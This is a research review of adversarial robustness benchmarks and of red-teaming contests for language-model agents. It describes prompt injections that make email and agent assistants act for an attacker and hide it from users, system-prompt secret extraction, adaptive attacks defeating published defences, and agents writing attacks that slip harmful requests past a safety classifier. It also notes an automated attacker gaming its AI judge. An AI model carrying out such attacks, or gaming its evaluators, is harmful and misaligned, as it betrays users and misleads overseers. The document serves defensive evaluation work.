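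Repeating the runs also showed that some methods are unstable. ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one of its three runs probably failed almost completely. RobustBench can't detect this instability because it tests only one trained network per entry.

Results on one dataset don't always carry over to another. NuAT ranked second on CIFAR-10 but last on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly stable.

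They also raise a concern from their earlier work that huge synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate scores. Their benchmark excludes synthetic images but does not test whether this happens.

### One distance and one budget

Each RobustBench ranking of models under attack uses one distance measure and one perturbation budget, which designers know when they train their models. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations, colour changes, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to compressed JPEG data.

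Some of these 180 attacks are much harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore compared each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 · (model's accuracy under the attack) / (specialist's accuracy under the attack)

A model's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model that is right 45% of the time when the specialist is right 60% of the time scores 75. The best model averaged 67.76 over all the attacks. But every model did very badly against at least one attack. The highest worst-case score was 3.30, meaning that against its worst attack, that model was right about a thirtieth as often as the specialist.

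Training for one distance still gave some protection against other changes. A model trained only against L∞ attacks at 8/255 had the best score of the 16 models against elastic distortions, but that score was only 38.48. A model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together had the best average.

Larger networks had helped on RobustBench but were no advantage here. In separate experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A million synthetic images raised the average score but made little difference to the worst score.

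RobustBench also takes its CIFAR-10 test images from the same collection as the training images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* cites OODRobustBench as a broader test, which measures adversarial robustness on images that also differ from the training data in ways other than the attack.

Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution rises. They also consider the changes it makes to images unrealistically strong. The 727 invalid images partly support this objection, because a change that alters what a picture shows is not subtle. But a smaller L∞ budget alone would not make the test realistic, because models that resist small pixel changes can still fail badly under elastic distortions.

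### SABRE

SABRE, a defence published at the security conference IEEE S&P in 2024, processes each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The SABRE paper reported an attack success rate of 11% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of SABRE's code and reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

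The line applied BPDA, which is meant for steps without a useful gradient. SABRE's processing step had one, and BPDA replaced it with a worse approximation. The designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a small change:

| Version | What went wrong in the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% |
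| Second, with rounded pixels | The gradient of the rounding step pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Third, with a different rounding step | The gradient was zero | Ignored the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, without rounding | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself because the designers could not supply one. They released a trained model with the third version, and the same kind of attack worked.

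The reviewers could have found two clear warning signs in the original paper without running any code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where no model can do better than guessing. It also reported that a speech-recognition model was more accurate under PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 evaluation guidelines and a screenshot of the paper.

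### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A second defence from 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere", was harder to dismiss because its designers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had tested it with AutoAttack. It gives a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that one very confident layer can't determine the result on its own. The designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

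Attacks aimed at a particular class also produced patterns resembling that class. This often happens with robust networks, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the released code and built up a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
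|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attack a better gradient, and the resulting images also fooled the original defence. These scores come from 100 test images, so the sampling error is about three points, far too small to explain the drop. The designers had not released their larger, adversarially trained versions, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them.

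The result supports RobustBench's decision to exclude randomised models, for which the standard AutoAttack score can be far too high. An existing check would also have shown that the evaluation was weak. The check retrains the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the designers' attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

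The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious bug of its own, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and its code measured the changes at each stage against the previous stage's output instead of the original image. As a result, some changes were ten times larger than the threat model allowed. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, and they recommend that other attackers do the same.

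### Planting mistakes to find weak points

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Yoojin Jung and Sebastian Szyller of Aalto University propose a way to find weak points that an average such as robust accuracy can hide. They add canaries, images with deliberately wrong labels, to the training set and measure how easily an attack can make the trained model give the correct labels.

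To choose the canaries, they first train a reference model on the original data. For an image x with correct label y, the new label w is the wrong class with the highest logit. They then pick the images with the lowest value of:

(z_y − z_w) − ε · ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_w)‖₁

The first part is the correct class's lead over the wrong one, and the second estimates how much of that lead an attack could remove within an L∞ budget of ε. If the lead is 2, the gradient's absolute values add up to 50 and ε is 8/255, the result is about 0.4, so the image lies close to the model's decision boundary.

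The defence then trains as usual, with 1% or 5% of the training images replaced by canaries. Jung and Szyller keep the canaries for which the trained model gives the planted label, and run PGD for 20 steps towards the correct one. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored to the correct label |
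|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the model misclassifies. The three defences are within three points of each other in robust accuracy but differ by up to 27 points on the canaries. Against Mądry's method, the attack restored 61% of the learned canaries using half the budget. The standard test did not detect the differences between the defences or the failures at small budgets.

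Jung and Szyller also tested certified defences. With randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the certificate covered an average L2 distance of 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries. The attack never succeeded within a certified distance, so the guarantees held.

The canary results are less clear evidence about ordinary images. A successful attack on a canary moves the model from a planted false label to the correct one, which the rest of the training data supports, so success may partly show that the model learned the false label only weakly. The comparison between defences is also imperfect, because each defence's model learned a different share of the canaries. The audit is better evidence that averages can hide weak points than that TRADES is the safest of the three.

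### How well adversarial training has held up

Defenders can reply that neither SABRE nor "Ensemble everything everywhere" appears in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and that the gains from adversarial training have mostly survived stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom are known for breaking defences, write that empirical defences always end up broken unless they use adversarial training.

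The leaderboard largely supports this. For 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, another attack has lowered the score below AutoAttack's. Eleven of the 16 are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and their scores fell by at most 0.13 points. The other five change the network's design or combine several networks, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 11 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the score of the top adversarially trained entry by 0.01 points.

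In one case, a mathematical proof independently supports the leaderboard score. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so no future attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points. But that network classifies fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, and the large networks at the top of the leaderboard have no such guarantee.

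Adversarial training does not guarantee high robustness. Bilateral adversarial training scores 29.35% on the leaderboard, well below the 44.04% for Mądry's original method. Adversarial training works only if it uses attacks strong enough to find most of the model's mistakes.

The evidence from stronger attacks is also narrower than the number of entries suggests. All 11 of the small drops come from three papers that Sven Gowal co-wrote, and in each case the extra attack came from the models' own designers. For the remaining 82 models, including the 2024 record holder, the best known score is AutoAttack's. The leaderboard does not show how many of these have been tested with an attack designed for the specific model.

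## Contests for language models and agents, 2023 to 2026

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every model in a table faces the same perturbation budget. Language models have no agreed set of allowed inputs, so their robust accuracy has no exact definition. One extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the correct response should change. Attackers can also type whatever they like, so they have no reason to start from an existing text.

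Contest organisers limit where attackers can write and what they know. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions the model should follow. The injection is indirect if the text is in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send messages or edit files, so a successful injection can make it take harmful actions as well as produce bad text.

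Organisers also have to decide whether an attack worked. This is harder than checking an image classifier's answer against the correct label, because a language model's reply may be only partly harmful, or may seem to comply without giving anything useful. Some organisers choose goals that a simple program can check. Others use a second language model as the judge, which can make mistakes and can itself be attacked.

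People are often the best attackers of language models, so organisers use contests to recruit attackers as well as to compare defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing automated attacks on language models were slow, expensive and routinely worse than human experts. It contrasts this with image classifiers, where simple programs such as PGD find adversarial examples far better than a person could.

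### Fixed phrases and secret strings

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was one of the first large contests of this kind. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, each of which gave a model an ordinary task such as translation. More than 2,800 people tried to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. A program could check whether an attempt had succeeded, and because the target phrase was harmless, the organisers did not have to collect dangerous text. Entrants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's FLAN-T5. The organisers reran every official entry with as little randomness as the models allowed.

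Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought them robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

HackAPrompt also shows that a raw success rate can depend heavily on which prompts are counted. In the contest's practice area, 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts tried worked, compared with about 83% of the 41,596 prompts in official entries. The models and tasks were the same, but people mostly entered prompts they had already tested.

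The scoring rule rewarded short prompts and difficult targets. For a successful prompt of |p| tokens (words or parts of words), the score was:

score = w · d · (10,000 − |p|)

Here d is the challenge's difficulty, which the organisers estimated on a scale from 1 to 10, and w is 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other models. The total prize fund was $37,500. ChatGPT, with its double score, attracted 276,506 prompts, and FLAN-T5, which had its own $2,000 prize, attracted 227,801. GPT-3 attracted 55,854, although it was the default choice and the organisers had expected it to attract the most. Entrants evidently chose models for the extra rewards.

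The organisers of HackAPrompt built all the targets themselves. In a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, entrants built them, as they had in the 2017 NIPS contest. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39 teams submitted 72 defences. Each defence had to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a secret string in the model's instructions. It consisted of extra instructions, a Python filter and a second filter run by a language model.

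A model that refuses every request never leaks anything, so the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary requests. Only 44 of the 72 passed. Once the defences were final, attackers could practise on each one as much as they liked, with random secrets. They then had a limited number of interactions to extract a fixed secret. The best defence was the one the fewest teams broke, and the best attackers were those who extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts.

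These rules corrected a major weakness of the 2017 contest, whose attackers could neither see nor query the defences. At SaTML, attackers could adapt to each defence, and they broke all 44 at least once, although they extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 conversations. Of the 65 attacking teams, 30 never succeeded. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attackers often assumed, correctly, that other teams had built defences like their own.

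Attackers could send several messages in one conversation. About 15% of successful conversations contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. A test that allowed only one message would have missed some of the successful attacks.

### An email assistant as the target

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, entrants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the results, researchers had proposed many defences against indirect injections but had rarely tested them systematically against attackers who adapt, as entrants could here. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 registered participants in 224 teams, who made 370,724 attempts. They competed for $10,000.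 Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved, which gave them a reason to work on the strongest defences. By contrast, breaking one defence completely in the 2017 contest was worth less than one point.

### Contests for agents

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened the Arena, an online platform for such contests, in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first contest involved chatbots and that entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day.

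From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a larger contest for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. In one scenario, an attack succeeded if a medical assistant disclosed another patient's records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Some of the 22 models were not yet on the market, and the organisers hid the models' names from entrants.

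Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the contest tested. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, and direct attacks in 5.7%. Entrants shared $171,800 in prizes for number of successes, speed and being first to break a model.

An AI judge made the first decision on each attack, and entrants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. Appeals mainly correct wrongful rejections, because entrants have no reason to report attacks that were wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues later applied a stricter AI judge before turning successful attacks into a benchmark, so some of the 62,000 attacks originally accepted might not have passed a closer check.

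In a second Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid this from the user in its final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The scenarios included 18 for agents with specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, the attacker had to make an assistant that was sorting a user's email mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

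Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each of one to three criteria. Every score had to exceed 7, a threshold the team based on its experience of earlier contests and did not test on the new data. Entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their 271,588 attempts, and the rest counted as failures.

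The contests differed in who supplied the defences, what counted as success and how much the organisers published:

| Contest | Who supplied the defences | What counted as success | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | The organisers | A fixed phrase or hidden key in the output | All prompts |
| SaTML, 2024 | Competing teams | A correct guess of the secret | All accepted defences, all conversations and the contest's code |
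| LLMail-Inject | The organisers | An action that the email's author wanted | A dataset of attacks |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | AI companies, through their models | A breach of the agent's rules, as decided by an AI judge or on appeal | Results and examples, with a private leaderboard |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | AI companies, through their models | Usually a harmful action and a reply that hid it | Test software and 95 attacks on one model |

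These are the totals for four of them:

| Contest | Attackers | Attempts | Successes | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt (practice area) | Over 2,800 people | 560,161 | 43,295 | 1 of 10 challenges |
| SaTML, 2024 | 65 teams | 137,063 | 5,461 | 0 of 44 defences |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 0 of 22 models |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 people | 271,588 | 8,648 | 0 of 13 models |

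The last column marks a model as broken after a single successful attack, which hides large differences between models. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13.

### Twelve published defences

Gray Swan's contests mainly tested models as their developers had trained them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some of which add instructions to a model, retrain it or filter what it reads. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed set of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

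"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) tested each defence against attacks that learned from its responses, and attack success rates rose above 90% for most defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time.

Eight of the defences went through tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks for agents. These results are for seven that Nasr and colleagues combined with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

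| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success rate of a fixed attack | Success rate of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.23% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75.26% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.20% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72.16% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 58.76% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39.18% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 57.73% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39.18% | 0% | 71% |

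Adaptive search got past both MELON and PIGuard, which had each scored perfectly against the fixed attack. PIGuard, a filter, resisted best but almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much harmless text, a problem that SaTML's organisers had tried to exclude by testing defences on ordinary requests.

The choice of model also mattered. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini withstood the fixed attack every time, but adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can distinguish trusted instructions from other content, lowered that to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini too.

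They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. It had 40 challenges, some with defences and some without, and entrants did not know which were which. People beat every challenge. The organisers compared them with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence:

| Attacker | Combinations beaten |
|---|---|
| All human entrants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
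| Automated search | 69% |

The top row overstates people's advantage because up to several hundred entrants tried each combination, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Three entrants tried all 29 combinations, and the search beat two of them but lost to the best. Even this comparison is rough because, as Nasr and colleagues note, people spent different amounts of effort on different combinations.

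Judging was a problem here too. AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong, and human judges had to decide appeals. In other tests, the automated attacker learned to get high scores from the judge without achieving the real goal, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

The study left out an important type of defence called "plan-then-execute", in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot change which tools it uses. Nasr and colleagues excluded these defences because the study's attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a message before it can know what to do next. Still, the result covers only 12 defences, chosen for their variety, and does not show that every approach fails.

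### Gray Swan's 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the earlier contest on indirect injections. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. It appears to have published no results by early December.

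Testing more capable agents is riskier, because an agent under attack might do damage outside the contest. Gray Swan runs the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that imitate real systems. The company and outside testers look for ways out of them beforehand, and Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs of escape. A human entrant has to stay in charge of each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

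The public Arena now offers only models with their guardrails in place. For the earlier contest, Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off separate safety filters so that it would test the models alone. Success rates for the same model are therefore not directly comparable between the two events.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The most successful attacker in the first contest was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it active. The new Arena includes beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid testing work.

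*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants completed the first of 11 challenges, and about 34% completed the last, which had several layers of defence. If only the most skilled attackers can make progress on a target, its score depends heavily on whether they take part.

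### Failures are easier to find than rankings

Contests are good at finding failures because each successful attack leaves behind a text that others can examine and rerun. They also bring in attackers who have no stake in the defence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with Gray Swan on the analysis of the earlier injection contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another advantage of contests over fixed tests, which cannot keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target as real attackers do.

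Ranking the targets is harder, because the success rate depends on the attackers as well as the model. Suppose two models are equally robust, and on each of them experts succeed in 10% of their attempts and beginners in 1%. If experts make 10% of the attempts on the first model and 40% on the second, the success rates will be 1.9% and 4.6%, so the second model will look more than twice as vulnerable.

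In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, submissions succeeded more often when PromptGuard was filtering the text than when there was no defence for five of the six models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to help attackers, so it is more likely that the two challenges attracted different people or different amounts of practice.

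OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 agent contest, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit such effects by giving the models different random names for each entrant. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest. The team takes this as evidence that the differences come from the models. But similar numbers of attackers don't guarantee similar skill, and they acknowledge that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

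The team later ran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the contest against all the models, which removed most of the differences in attackers' effort. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, had a rate of 45%, lower than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. The top of the ranking is therefore more reliable than the bottom. Part of Gemini's poor contest result came from computer-use scenarios, which three of the other models could not attempt.

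Each attack in the contest ran only once, although the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. When the team repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The published uncertainty ranges don't capture this variation. For example, the success rate for agents with specialised tools is 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were many attempts, and it doesn't account for which people happened to enter.

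Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because entrants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas real attackers would usually know less. The rates are not a strict upper bound, however, because they reflect what these 464 people achieved in the time available, and a more skilled attacker with the same information might succeed more often.

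### Sponsors and access to the data

The companies whose models take part also help run these events. Anthropic proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and commented on its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan sells testing services to several of the companies it ranks. These companies can influence which scenarios and safeguards a contest includes, even if nobody interferes with the scores.

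There is no sign that sponsors changed the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first, but Amazon had also helped design the scenarios, and its Nova 1 Premier was one of the easiest models to fool in the later replay. Hiding the model names and involving two government institutes were further safeguards. Having outsiders repeat the analysis would be a stronger safeguard, but this is difficult because most of the attacks are secret.

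The full datasets from HackAPrompt and the SaTML contest are public. Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave all the attacks to UK AISI and CAISI. It publicly released only 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any of the closed models. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark. Keeping the other attacks private makes misuse less likely and stops developers from training their models on the test, but it also means that readers cannot check most of the ranking themselves.

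### When old attacks become a test set

Organisers often turn the successful attacks from a contest into a benchmark, which can work well for a while. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 agent contest and tried them on models that had not taken part, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks caused failures in nearly all the scenarios when the team tried enough of them.

A low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe, although a high one proves that it is vulnerable. Developers may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones, and nobody has yet looked for attacks tailored to it. GPT-5 Mini's perfect record against AgentDojo's fixed attack shows how misleading a low success rate can be.

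The results also depend on which model the attacks originally fooled. The 44 benchmark attacks that had originally fooled Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark that consists mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make strong ones look safer than they are, and most of the attacks in this benchmark came from the less robust models.

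Replaying old attacks also favours new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have made the newer model more robust, but the benchmark included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. To compare the two fairly, people would have to attack Gemini 3 Pro directly. Gray Swan aims to hold new contests every quarter, with current models and new scenarios, so that its results don't depend on old attacks.

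## Automated attackers as evaluators, 2021 to 2026

Contests depend on skilled attackers, and organisers must bring them back whenever a new model or defence appears. A program that designed its own attacks could make this testing much cheaper. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but other researchers soon began to automate parts of the work.

### Searching over known attacks

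Experts who design adaptive attacks reuse many of the same techniques. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Chengyuan Yao and colleagues turned these techniques into parts that a program can combine. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), chooses among eight existing attacks, their settings and a range of loss functions. It can also make the defended network easier to attack by removing a layer or using BPDA to replace the layer's gradient. It computes adversarial examples on the simplified network but counts only those that also fool the original, so a poor simplification can't produce a false success.

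There are far too many combinations to try them all. A³ first looks for the most useful simplification, then tests many candidate attacks on a few images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. For example, it might run 64 candidates on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 and the best four on 400. That takes 11,200 single-image runs, while testing all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600. A³ then starts a new search using only the images that the best attack failed to break.

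On 10 of the 24 defences tested, A³ produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its results were similar or slightly better. Some old attacks proved useful because they were weak; against one defence, a weak attack evaded a detector that a stronger one would have triggered.

A³ can only combine parts that people have supplied. Yao and colleagues left experts to invent new parts, and in 2021 they thought automated tools could not devise truly new attacks. A³ also needs a working copy of the defence whose layers it can remove or replace. Many published defences exist only as old research code, which somebody has to get running first.

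### A benchmark built from real research code

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could carry out a whole attack, from reading the code to producing adversarial examples. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o then cut those to 1,652 that might describe defences. From these, the team manually selected 211 defences that had public code and differed from one another.

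Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The team managed to run the defences from 46 papers. Some papers had more than one defence or more than one version of the code, so the benchmark has 51 real implementations. It also has 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which are published defences that the course's designers rewrote to be short and easy to analyse.

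For each defence, an agent may receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered copies of the images that stay within the budget, which is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent can use any method and any amount of computing. In early tests, access to the paper did not help and sometimes made the results worse, mostly because the agents got stuck before the description became useful.

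Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the full range of robust accuracies, but they also count how many defences an agent breaks. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. For example, if a defence classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, the attack has to push accuracy below 45%. No attack can break a sufficiently robust defence, so even a perfect attacker might score less than 100%.

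General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore built a special agent that worked in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable (so that it has a gradient to follow), try FGSM, then extend the attack to PGD. These are the numbers of real implementations, out of 51, on which each model completed each step:

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
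|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it failed at the first step on 20 of the 51 implementations, before robustness mattered. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Messy code explains much of why the agents did worse on real defences than on teaching exercises, where the important part is easy to find.

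Other failures came from a poor understanding of attacks. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence obfuscated its gradients and PGD failed, the agent never found the right fix, a task that Tramèr's team thought required an expert.

The final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, added a newer model, Claude Opus 4. These are the shares of defences broken in the two versions:

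| Attacker | Version | Teaching exercises | Real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the March version's counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from six to nine of the 51. Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences. A test of exercises alone would not have shown most of that improvement.

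Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for models released in 2026. Current agents would probably score higher than agents did in 2025, because many of the 2025 failures were ordinary programming problems and agents have since become much better at programming.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget for each test. The agents wrote new attack algorithms, tested them and tried to improve on the results. People could step in if an agent got stuck or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

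One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens requests for harmful content. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of 40 harmful test requests past it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced quite different algorithms in two independent runs. The best from the first run got 75% of the requests past the model, and the best from the second got 80%. The agent also developed an attack on three other models that had a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, even though the agent had never tested it on that model. The best published algorithm had an 82% success rate after automatic tuning.

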